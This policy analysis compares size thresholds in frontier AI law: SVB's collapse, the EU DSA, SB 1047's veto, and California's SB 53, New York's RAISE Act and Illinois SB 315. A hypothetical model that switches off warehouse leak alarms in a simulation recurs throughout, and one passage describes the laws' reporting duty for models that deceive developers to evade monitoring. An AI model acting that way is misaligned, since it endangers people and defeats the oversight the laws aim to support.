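The 2018 law let the Federal Reserve apply stricter rules to banks with at least $100 billion in assets, so regulators did not have to exempt SVB. They chose to relax many of those rules in 2019. Some of the changes went further than the law required, as bankregblog points out in *The Upcoming Congressional Hearings on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank*.

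In a review of its own part in SVB's failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) called the collapse "a textbook case of mismanagement" and said its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. It also blamed the looser rules, which had left SVB with lower capital and liquidity requirements. It said stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" (quoted in Reg Report, *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023) but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

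The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, argues in *How 2018 Regulatory Rollbacks Set the Stage for the Silicon Valley Bank* that the 2018 rollbacks made Silicon Valley Bank's failure more likely. It wants regulators to restore liquidity rules for banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, told ABC 17 News that the bank might have been less exposed to a run under the 2010 rules.

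Others see the threshold as a side issue. Matthew Richardson, a finance professor at New York University, told the same outlet that he had disagreed with the big increase but did not think it "would have made any difference in this case". The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, points to inflation and the Federal Reserve's tightening of credit. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) describes a bank that relied on a narrow group of customers and on uninsured deposits, put much of the money into long-term securities and removed its protection against rising interest rates.

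The inspector general also criticised how supervisors handled SVB's growth. According to American Banker, one Federal Reserve team supervised banks with $10 billion to $100 billion in assets, and another supervised larger ones. The first team did not adapt as SVB grew, and the Fed then mishandled the bank's transfer to the second. Davis Polk, a law firm, argues that if the problem was how supervisors treated SVB when it had between $50 billion and $100 billion, stricter rules for every bank above $100 billion would be "a serious mistake".

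The evidence supports roughly the Federal Reserve's own claim, that the old threshold would have given SVB more protection against losses and withdrawals but that its managers could still have ruined it. Total assets were also a poor measure of the danger, since a bank of the same size with insured deposits and short-term securities would have been much less vulnerable to higher interest rates. Bommasani and colleagues make the general point in their report for California that lawmakers should be able to replace a metric as well as change its value.

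Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took nearly four years to grow a little over fourfold, and its supervisors still fell behind. An AI developer can grow that much in months. If a regulator only starts paying attention when a company files its yearly revenue, the company may already have released several frontier models. The Federal Reserve at least had the power to tighten the rules for a bank of SVB's size without a new statute. The FRONTIER Act would not allow this, because it only grants the power to raise thresholds.

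### Who counts as a user

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, measures size by audience. A platform with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, can become a "very large online platform". It must then assess the risks its service creates for society and pay for an independent audit every year. Participants in Toner and Fist's workshops suggested a similar test for AI models, to measure how far a model had become part of everyday life.

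The German fashion retailer Zalando went to court over how its users were counted. It sells its own stock and also lets other companies sell through its site, and only the second activity makes it a platform under the act. More than 83 million people a month used the site, but Zalando argued that only about 30 million should count. In September 2025 the EU's General Court sided with the European Commission. Zalando could not show which visitors had seen the other sellers' offers, so the Commission could count them all.

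That ruling puts the burden on the company that keeps poor records, which seems sensible, since otherwise a company would benefit from not collecting the data. Cases involving AI developers would be harder. If a law firm's software sends questions to Northfield's model, the firm's lawyers may not know they are using it, and Northfield may see only one customer. Counting the lawyers would better show how many people a faulty model could affect, but Northfield would have to get the number from the law firm.

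### Fixed costs and competition

The argument for exempting small companies is that fixed compliance costs take up a larger share of their revenue. A $5 million cost would be half the revenue of a developer that brings in $10 million, 1% for one that brings in $500 million, and about 0.01% for one that brings in $47 billion.

Published estimates for AI laws are much smaller, though they concern rules that depend on how a system is used and apply to companies of every size. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements for an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, would cost €6,000 to €7,000, and that checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. A supporting study by the think tank CEPS and two consultancies estimated that a company with no quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. That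 is a fifth to a third of yearly revenue for a company that earns €1 million, and less than 0.1% for one that earns €500 million. A size threshold is meant to address this difference in burden, but the figures are of little use for estimating the cost of a frontier safety framework.

The French study also suggests that thresholds help small firms. In its model with flexible wages, their profits rise by about 7%, because they escape the duties and can hire workers at lower wages, while large firms' profits fall by more than 1%. The drawback is that some of those small firms survive only because better-run rivals limit their growth or employ fewer people.

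Critics make the opposite argument, that regulation protects incumbents. Toner and Fist warn of "regulatory capture", in which powerful companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Even a rule covering only large companies could help them, because a challenger has to become large to compete. A $5 million compliance cost takes 5% of the profit of a challenger with $500 million in revenue and a 20% margin, but only 0.05% of the profit of an incumbent a hundred times larger with the same margin. The challenger might prefer to sell itself to the incumbent, which already employs people to do compliance work. The French model can't be used to estimate how often this would happen, because it assumes that no firm can influence prices.

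The first argument seems stronger for a duty to publish a framework and report accidents. The threshold spares small developers a cost that could be serious for them, and a cost of 5% of profit is unlikely to stop a company whose sales double every year. The second argument becomes stronger as duties become more expensive. If compliance cost $100 million a year, it would wipe out the challenger's profit, and the break-even point in the earlier example would move to $1 billion. Unlimited liability could have a similar effect if insurers refused to cover it or charged a new company much more than an established one.

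Exempting small companies does not necessarily win their support. Start-ups opposed California's SB 1047 despite its $100 million training-cost threshold.

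## California's SB 1047: size joined to liability, and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The bill went through about ten rounds of amendments, according to the legislative tracking service LegiPlex, before Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The amendments excluded more small developers from its scope and weakened several liability provisions, but more legislators voted against the bill at the end than at the beginning.

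### Which models the bill covered

In March 2024 the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The March text had no cost test, and it would have covered a model trained with only 2 × 10^25 operations if a company had used better data to make it match a 10^26-operation model.

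By June the bill no longer had the benchmark alternative, and it covered a new model only if the model's computing costs also exceeded $100 million at market prices. Wiener wanted to focus on "the well-resourced developers of the largest and most powerful frontier models", according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. In a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, he told an Assembly committee that the bill was "not about smaller AI models".

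From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million cost threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) accepted that cheaper computing might one day make a lower figure necessary. The leading models of the time used roughly a tenth of the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, so the bill would not yet have applied to any of them.

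A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have become the developer of a new covered model. Below that threshold, the original developer would have remained responsible for the modified copy. The Assembly committee doubted that any developer could guarantee the safety of so many possible modifications. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, begins to change a model's behaviour. By these figures, that is about one 65-millionth of GPT-4's training data.

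In August the legislature added a cost test of $10 million for fine-tuning. The compute threshold for fine-tuning was 3 × 10^25 operations, which cost about $34 million at $2 per chip-hour, so the new test would have changed little at first. It would have mattered more later, because the agency could lower the compute threshold but not the dollar figure. Nathan Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. His *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* presents the fixed dollar figure as a permanent protection for small developers.

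The definition of a "covered model derivative", the term for modified copies, also included the $10 million figure, perhaps by mistake. Under a literal reading, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Someone who spent $500 removing a model's safeguards might therefore have produced neither a covered model nor a derivative. The Attorney General could still have argued that the original model had "materially enabled" any resulting harm.

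### What a developer had to do

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required developers to meet several duties before they began training a model. They had to protect the model against theft and misuse, and write a "safety and security protocol" detailed enough for an outsider to check whether they were following it. They also had to be able to shut down the training and every copy of the model under their control. The protocol had to describe when they would do so, and they had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

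The bill required the developer to assess, before releasing the model, whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it internally for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance. The bill also required an independent audit every year from 2026, a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior officer, and a report to the Attorney General within 72 hours of a safety incident.

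The bill's critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model that, with little human supervision, did something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted. The bill did not define "mass casualties".

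The developer's central duty was to take reasonable care to prevent these harms. A court would consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of others developing similarly powerful models. This resembles ordinary negligence, with the published protocol as part of the evidence.

The bill would have let the Attorney General sue for damages, including punitive damages, and for a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for later violations. If that computing had cost $112 million, the limits would have been about $11 million and $34 million; if it had cost $1 billion, $100 million and $300 million. The model's size affected both whether the bill applied and how much the developer might have to pay.

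A violation that injured one person or damaged property was enough for a penalty, even if it caused no critical harm. In the ammonia case, suppose Northfield's model was over the thresholds and Northfield had ignored its own protocol. The Attorney General could have argued that this violation injured the neighbour and sought a penalty. Northfield would have replied that a protocol meant to prevent mass casualties had nothing to do with a warehouse's leak alarms. Any penalty would have gone to a state enforcement fund. The bill preserved the neighbour's existing claims but gave her no new ones.

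Northfield also could not have used its contract with the warehouse to pass on its liability under the bill. If it had split itself into several companies to avoid paying, a court could have held them jointly liable, provided the split was unreasonable and would have kept the state from recovering the money.

### How the August amendments weakened liability

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill if the legislature made a long list of changes. It mainly objected to penalties before any harm had occurred. The company's leaders had spent months writing its own safety framework, and they found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. Anthropic thought a state agency with less experience could easily require the wrong precautions.

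Anthropic proposed that the state require developers to publish a safety protocol and be honest about it, but let them decide what was in it. A developer would share liability for a catastrophe if a poor protocol had materially contributed to it. Anthropic's reason was that a laptop manufacturer cannot prevent a terrorist from using its machine to plan an attack, whereas an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help.

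The committee passed the bill with amendments on 15 August. The main changes to liability and enforcement were these:

| Provision | Before the August amendments | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "reasonable care" |
| Civil penalties on developers | possible without any harm | harm or an imminent threat to public safety required, apart from labour-law violations |
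| Yearly filing | certified under penalty of perjury | signed statement, no perjury clause |
| Court orders | full shutdown and deletion named as remedies | injunctions, with neither remedy named |
| Link to the harm | "caused or enabled" | "caused or materially enabled" |
| Oversight | new Frontier Model Division | existing Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board |

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" is probably the most important. Suppose a developer tests a model thoroughly for a year, but the model later helps somebody cause $800 million in damage to a power grid. Under the earlier wording, the state could have argued that the tests did not provide reasonable assurance. The final wording would give the developer a good defence if other careful developers would have run the same tests.

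The new limit allowed civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. A company that refused to publish a protocol, without causing either, could have faced an injunction but no civil penalty. This made the disclosure duties harder to enforce, although Anthropic had wanted the state to keep its powers over failures to publish.

The narrower causal link helped developers whose models had made little difference to the harm. Calvin gives the example of a malicious person who modifies a safe model but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch. The original developer would not be liable. The bill also excluded harms from information that was already public, but the August amendments narrowed this exception to information that an ordinary person could reasonably find. The developer of a model that combined obscure virology papers into instructions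 for a biological weapon could therefore still be liable.

Some of the changes made the bill stricter. The final version required developers to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions, instead of only sending them to the state. It also required audits from 2026 rather than 2028, as in the June version, though it no longer made developers obtain a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a model.

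On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was about halfway between its original version and the one Anthropic had proposed. Anthropic now thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, but was not certain. It still worried that the Attorney General could seek an injunction before any harm occurred, and that auditors would have to judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

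### The votes and the arguments

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. The Assembly passed the amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the changes the next day by 30 to 9, according to LegiPlex. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) instead gives 49 to 15 for the Assembly, and the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* gives 29 to 9 for the final Senate vote.

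A weaker bill therefore lost support in the Senate, although it might have lost more without the amendments.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, all advocacy groups, sponsored SB 1047. Its supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, and Devon Mathis, a Republican in the Assembly. ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* reported that Mathis spoke in debate of the danger to power and water systems.

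The supporters' best argument was that the bill mostly required what leading developers had already promised to do. Seven companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023, including testing by outside experts. Anthropic pointed out in its August letter that some companies had still not adopted detailed safety protocols, and that nothing prevented others from making misleading claims about theirs. Hinton wanted legislation "with real teeth". The supporters also doubted that Congress would act soon.

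The California Chamber of Commerce, the industry associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress, and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, also lists OpenAI as an opponent. Some prominent Democrats objected too, including Nancy Pelosi, who was concerned about its effect on innovation. A letter of 19 August to the Assembly's speaker, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), welcomed the amendments but still described substantial problems in the bill's basic design.

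CalChamber (2024) argued early on that the federal government should deal with the subject. Its harder objection, quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, was that liability should rest with the person who intends harm, because a developer cannot foresee or block every use of a model. Anthropic's laptop comparison is a partial answer. A developer can train a model to refuse many dangerous requests but has much less control once users can alter the model.

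Opponents also objected to a requirement in an early version that developers consider, before training a model, whether they could rule out dangerous capabilities. They said this was impossible because developers could not test a model that did not yet exist. The Senate committee replied that a developer unsure of the answer could still train the model if it took precautions. The Assembly later removed the pre-training step and required every covered developer to assess its model after training.

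### Start-ups and open models

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued in a letter of 2 August that the bill would make start-ups liable, despite Wiener's assurances to the contrary. Many start-ups had raised well over $100 million, and the firm expected far more models to pass the thresholds as computing power grew.

The bill counted the market price of the computing used for a single model, not salaries or total funding, so the amount a company had raised was weak evidence that the bill would cover it. A start-up could raise $300 million and train ten models for $20 million each without any of them qualifying. But a start-up planning one very large model could be covered, because the bill had no revenue test.

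Andreessen Horowitz also said that at least three existing models exceeded the fine-tuning threshold, but its figures were for those models' total training. The threshold counted only computing used to fine-tune a covered model, and no covered model yet existed.

It made a better point about cost, since the July text still lacked the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning. According to Calvin, the August amendments also made clear that only a company's own fine-tuning counted toward the threshold, so it could not become liable because of someone else's earlier computing.

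The letter seems wrong to claim that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The Assembly committee's June amendments had already limited "developer" to someone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above the threshold. A small company that added a search tool to an open model would not have become a developer.

The thresholds could not protect start-ups from the bill's indirect effects. A company that published a model's parameters would still have owed a duty of reasonable care over some modified copies, including ones it could no longer monitor or recall. The shutdown duty excluded copies outside the company's control, but the duty of care did not. If the risk of liability had persuaded large developers to stop publishing their models, start-ups that depended on those models would have suffered without being liable themselves. Start-ups might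 also have lost access to a closed model if a court had ordered its developer to withdraw it.

How serious this would have been depends on what reasonable care requires of an open developer. Most models could still be published if a court expected only thorough testing before release, but almost none could if it expected safeguards that nobody could remove. The sponsors had a convincing answer about who would have been liable, but they could not promise that developers would keep releasing open models.

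### The governor's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He thought safety protocols were necessary, wanted "severe consequences for bad actors", and accepted that a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing. He did not mention damages, reasonable care, start-ups or open models.

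He objected first that the size thresholds could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. A company that spent $2 million training a model on virology data, for example, would have no duties under SB 1047, however dangerous the model was. But exempting the largest models as well would not make that model safer, and the obvious remedy for a bill that missed dangerous models was to cover more of them.

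The March version would have come a little closer to meeting Newsom's complaint, because it included models that matched the performance of a 10^26-operation model with less computing. It might still have missed the virology model, which could be excellent at biology and poor at everything else. The legislature reassured small companies when it removed the performance test and added the cost test, but it also made the bill more vulnerable to Newsom's complaint.

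He also objected that the bill ignored whether people used a model in a high-risk setting, for important decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. This objection has some merit, because a developer whose huge model only wrote office letters would still have needed a safety protocol, a way to shut the model down and a yearly audit. The spring version had allowed developers to seek an exemption for models without dangerous capabilities, but the Assembly committee removed this option after industry groups said nobody could qualify before training.

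A test based on use would have handled deliberate misuse poorly, though. The same letter-writing model might be able to help plan a cyberattack, and an attacker would disregard whether its developer had approved it for high-risk settings. The developer has to discover such capabilities before release, when it may not know how people will use the model.

Together, these complaints point to a law that would cover dangerous models of every size but place fewer requirements on harmless uses. Such a law would be broader than SB 1047 in some respects and weaker in others, and it might have covered many of the small companies whose protection had dominated the debate. Third, Newsom wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, and he announced on the day of the veto that outside experts would help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov.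 Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

SB 53, which he signed a year later, drew on the experts' recommendations but did little to address his other two complaints. It kept the compute threshold, added a revenue test and made no exception for basic uses. It left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, compulsory audits, general duty of reasonable care and damages. Its disclosure rules were stricter than those in the final SB 1047 in one respect, since a large developer could be fined for failing to publish its framework even if nobody was harmed.

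The size threshold alone is therefore unlikely to explain the veto. Newsom may have objected to the heavier duties or the liability without saying so. He may also have thought a crude threshold acceptable for disclosure but not for stricter rules, a view close to Heim and Koessler's. Or the new expert advice may have satisfied him. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it praised the bill's disclosure requirements and criticised the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous attempt. But in its August 2024 letter, Anthropic had warned that disclosure alone would let companies publish very weak safety plans and face little more than public disapproval. It had suggested stronger liability for catastrophes as one way to make those plans effective.

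## State laws that passed: California, New York and Illinois

The experts Newsom appointed after his veto published their advice on 17 June 2025. By July 2026 California, New York and Illinois had each enacted a law on frontier developers. The three laws share most of their wording and use the same compute and revenue thresholds. They require developers to publish and report safety information, but none gives an injured person a new right to sue.

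### The experts' advice

Newsom had asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, to lead the work. Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any particular bill. Their basic advice was to choose a threshold that suits the purpose of the rule. A legislature that wants to spare start-ups can exempt companies by headcount or revenue. If it wants to prevent misuse, it can base the threshold on tests of what models can do, much as American law requires children's products to be tested for lead. If it fears large-scale disruption, it can count the people and businesses that rely on a model.

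They found tests of dangerous capabilities promising, but it was unclear which tests a regulator could trust. They thought training compute worked best as an easy-to-apply first filter, if legislators used it at all.

SB 53 uses compute in roughly that way. It then sorts developers by revenue, which spares small companies but does little to identify dangerous models. The act leaves capability thresholds to developers, who must publish their own thresholds for catastrophic risk in their frameworks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. This avoids the need to agree on tests, but a company can set its thresholds so high that its models never reach them.

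Bommasani and colleagues also wanted to require developers to report accidents to the government and to let users report them voluntarily. They advised starting with a short, tightly defined list of harms and expanding it later, because agencies in other fields had received so many trivial reports that they missed the important ones.

Their advice on whistleblowers began with a gap in existing law. Most protections cover employees who report illegal conduct, but a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law. SB 53 closes much of this gap indirectly by requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks, so an employee who reports a violation of the framework is now also reporting a breach of the law.

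The experts accepted that disclosure does not by itself compensate anybody who is harmed. None of their eight main principles deals with compensation.

### California's SB 53

Wiener wrote SB 53 as well as SB 1047. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, a Senate analysis, lists SB 53's sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The first two had also backed SB 1047, when Encode was called Encode Justice. The Assembly made its final amendments to SB 53 on 5 September 2025. The Senate accepted the changes on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

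The California Assembly's committee analysis stressed that the bill sets no particular safety standard. Developers have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, so a large developer could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it.

A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. A company may use a model internally long before selling it, so a public report at release would come too late to warn the state.

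The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Office may accept a federal reporting standard as a substitute, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

### New York's RAISE Act before and after

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025. It applied only to "large developers", which Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) describes as those that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators had promised to amend it. The amendment was introduced on 6 January 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley.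 It moved the act's start to 1 January 2027. The original act was due to take effect on the 90th day after it became law, about 19 March, roughly a week before Hochul signed the amendment.

| Provision | Bill of June 2025 | Act as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | developers with over $100 million in training compute costs | all frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
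| Dangerous models | no deployment if it could create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" | no such ban |
| Reportable incidents | could include outside breaches and alarming model behaviour | theft or loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
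| New right to sue for victims | none | none |

The sources for the June column are Hunton, IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* (for the penalties) and eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* (for the ban and the incidents). eWeek also lists mandatory outside audits, which may come from an earlier draft and are not in the final act.

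The most important provision removed from the RAISE Act was the ban on unsafe deployment. To enforce it, a court would have had to decide how much risk was reasonable, as under SB 1047. Under the final act, a court mostly has to check whether a company published the required documents, told the truth in them and did what it had promised. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the core transparency requirements as largely intact.

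The new size test changes which companies have the heavier duties. At $2 per chip-hour, two of the invented companies described earlier, Tarn and Varga, spent about $340 million and $225 million on training their models, so the June bill would have covered both. Neither has $500 million in yearly revenue, so the amended act doesn't require them to write a framework. It still requires one from the grocer Holloway, whose model cost about $135 million. The amendment also extended the law to frontier developers that had spent less than $100 million on training compute, which the June bill left out. They must now publish a short report with each new model and report incidents.

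Lower penalties weaken the incentive to comply. Suppose a framework and the work it requires cost $5 million a year. A developer that ignored the duty would have risked a $10 million penalty under the June bill, but risks only $1 million for a first violation under the final act. The Attorney General could seek a larger total penalty by treating each missing document as a separate violation, and bad publicity might cost the company more than the penalty.

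The New York State Legislature's final text also adds a disclosure requirement. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless it has filed a statement naming its contacts and main owners, which it must renew every two years. A privately held company has to list everyone who owns 5% or more, or did so in the past five years. The office can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day the statement is missing, but it does not decide whether a model is safe enough to release. It may also make regulations and consider adding further reporting duties, so the act could become stricter without a new statute.

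Large developers must pay the office's running costs in "pro rata" shares, but the act does not specify what the shares are proportional to. If the office cost $10 million a year and ten companies qualified, equal shares would be $1 million each. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and about 0.002% for one that earns $47 billion. Shares based on revenue would avoid this disadvantage for the smallest companies above the threshold.

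### Illinois and the yearly audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act copies most of its definitions and duties from California's and New York's laws. Its main addition is a yearly audit of every large frontier developer by an independent third party, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

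The auditor must have experience working with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

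The audit covers compliance with the act's section on frameworks and transparency. The auditor does not have to establish whether a model is safe. In the ammonia case, suppose Northfield had promised in its framework to withhold any model that disabled safety equipment in testing. An auditor who found the test record would have to report that Northfield had broken its promise. Without that promise, the same record might not have counted against Northfield in the audit.

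SB 1047 would also have required a yearly audit, but Anthropic worried that the auditors would have to judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Auditors in Illinois have an easier job because they can compare a company's conduct with a written document, though their findings will be useful only if that document contains specific commitments.

Illinois protects whistleblowers too. Under the Senate-passed text published by the Illinois General Assembly, a developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a serious danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee monthly updates on the investigation. Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are covered, so an engineer without those duties who discovered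 a problem would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. New York's act has no section on whistleblowers.

The duty to write and publish a framework also begins in 2028, but the disclosure statement and whistleblower duties start on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The delay matters little to a large developer that also operates in California, where it already needs a framework.

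### The three laws compared

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| All frontier developers | short report with each new model, incident reports, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | the same | the same |
| Extra duties on large ones | framework, risk summaries, internal-use summaries | also a disclosure statement every two years and a share of costs | also a yearly disclosure statement, a share of costs and a yearly audit |
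| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if life is at risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty on large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Who sues for it | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the discovery of the incident. New York's 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company might argue that New York's wording lets it wait for its own investigators to finish. Illinois mentions only reasonable belief, which makes that argument harder.

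A shorter reporting deadline helps little if the law excludes the most informative events. New York and Illinois require developers to report the theft of a model's parameters only if it causes death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied Northfield's model and nobody was hurt, Northfield would not have to report it. It also would not have had to report the simulation in which its model switched off the alarms. The state might therefore learn of the problem only after the neighbour was in hospital.

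This follows the experts' advice to start with a narrow list. But the experts also described systems in other fields that record near misses as well as harm, and a near miss is the kind of warning that would have helped the neighbour. The acts do require developers to report one type of incident even if nobody is injured. Developers must report when a model deceives them to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

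Law firms disagree about how well the three laws fit together. Levi and colleagues describe a patchwork of state rules, while Davis Wright Tremaine sees a de facto national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine seems closer to the truth on the main duties, because a developer can write one framework for all three states, report every incident within 72 hours and publish the Illinois audit. The developer still has to deal with three agencies and file two different disclosure statements.

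### What the injured neighbour gains

The New York and Illinois acts expressly create no private right of action, so a victim cannot sue a developer for violating them. Developers pay any penalty to the state. The penalty depends on the violation's severity, but the maximum is the same whether the violation hurts nobody or fifty people.

Neither act changes existing rights, so the neighbour can still sue Northfield for negligence. Incident reports are exempt from public records laws in all three states, but the Illinois audit could give her useful new evidence if the published, redacted version includes a finding that Northfield broke its own safety promise.

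She might also cite the findings at the start of New York's amendment, where the legislature wrote that public safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. The findings create no duty, but a judge might consider them when deciding what a careful developer would have done. Northfield could cite a clause that preserves its right to blame someone else, such as the warehouse, for the harm.

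### Supporters, opponents and enforcement

Anthropic endorsed SB 53. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315 in Illinois, where the House passed it unanimously and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* points out that both companies have to obey the Illinois law.

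In New York, industry advocates opposed the June bill and groups such as Encode supported it, according to IAPP. Encode's Adam Billen argued that legislators should not wait for harm to happen, as they had with social media. In November 2025, Leading the Future, a political committee whose funders include Andreessen Horowitz, announced that it would campaign against Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, in his race for Congress. Hochul signed the bill the following month, days after President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws, according to the National Law Review.

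The opponents failed to stop these laws but could claim some influence over them. To address the opponents' concerns, California legislators raised the revenue threshold and limited the Attorney General's powers. New York's concessions, which Hochul negotiated herself, went further.

A company might challenge one of these laws under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it. Bommasani and colleagues explain that courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure duty if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the duty is not too burdensome. A model's release date easily meets that test. A company's assessment of whether its model could help build a biological weapon is more open to dispute, so the duties on large developers are probably more vulnerable to such a challenge than the short report required from everyone.

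Only California has had much chance to enforce its act in 2026, because the final versions of the New York and Illinois acts take effect in January 2027. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well the reporting system works, because individual reports are confidential. California's Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing anonymised yearly summaries by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

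### Why these bills became law

The California Senate gave SB 1047 and SB 53 final approval by almost the same margin, but Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. Any explanation of SB 53's success therefore has to explain why he signed it.

Narrower duties are the most convincing reason these bills became law. SB 53 left out the heaviest duties in SB 1047, and Newsom signed it. New York is a second example. The bill that reached Hochul banned unsafe deployment and carried $30 million penalties, and she agreed to sign it once legislators had promised changes. The final version had no ban, and its penalties were one-tenth as large. Because the new size test was part of the same package of changes, we cannot tell which change she cared about most.

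The absence of new liability may also help explain why all three laws passed, since SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek damages for a catastrophe. But the New York case suggests that a governor may object to strict safety duties even when victims gain no new claim. IAPP reported that the June bill was not intended to create a private right of action, and its listed remedy was a civil penalty, yet Hochul still wanted it weakened. It is harder to say whether a modest disclosure law with liability would have passed, because none of the three states tried one.

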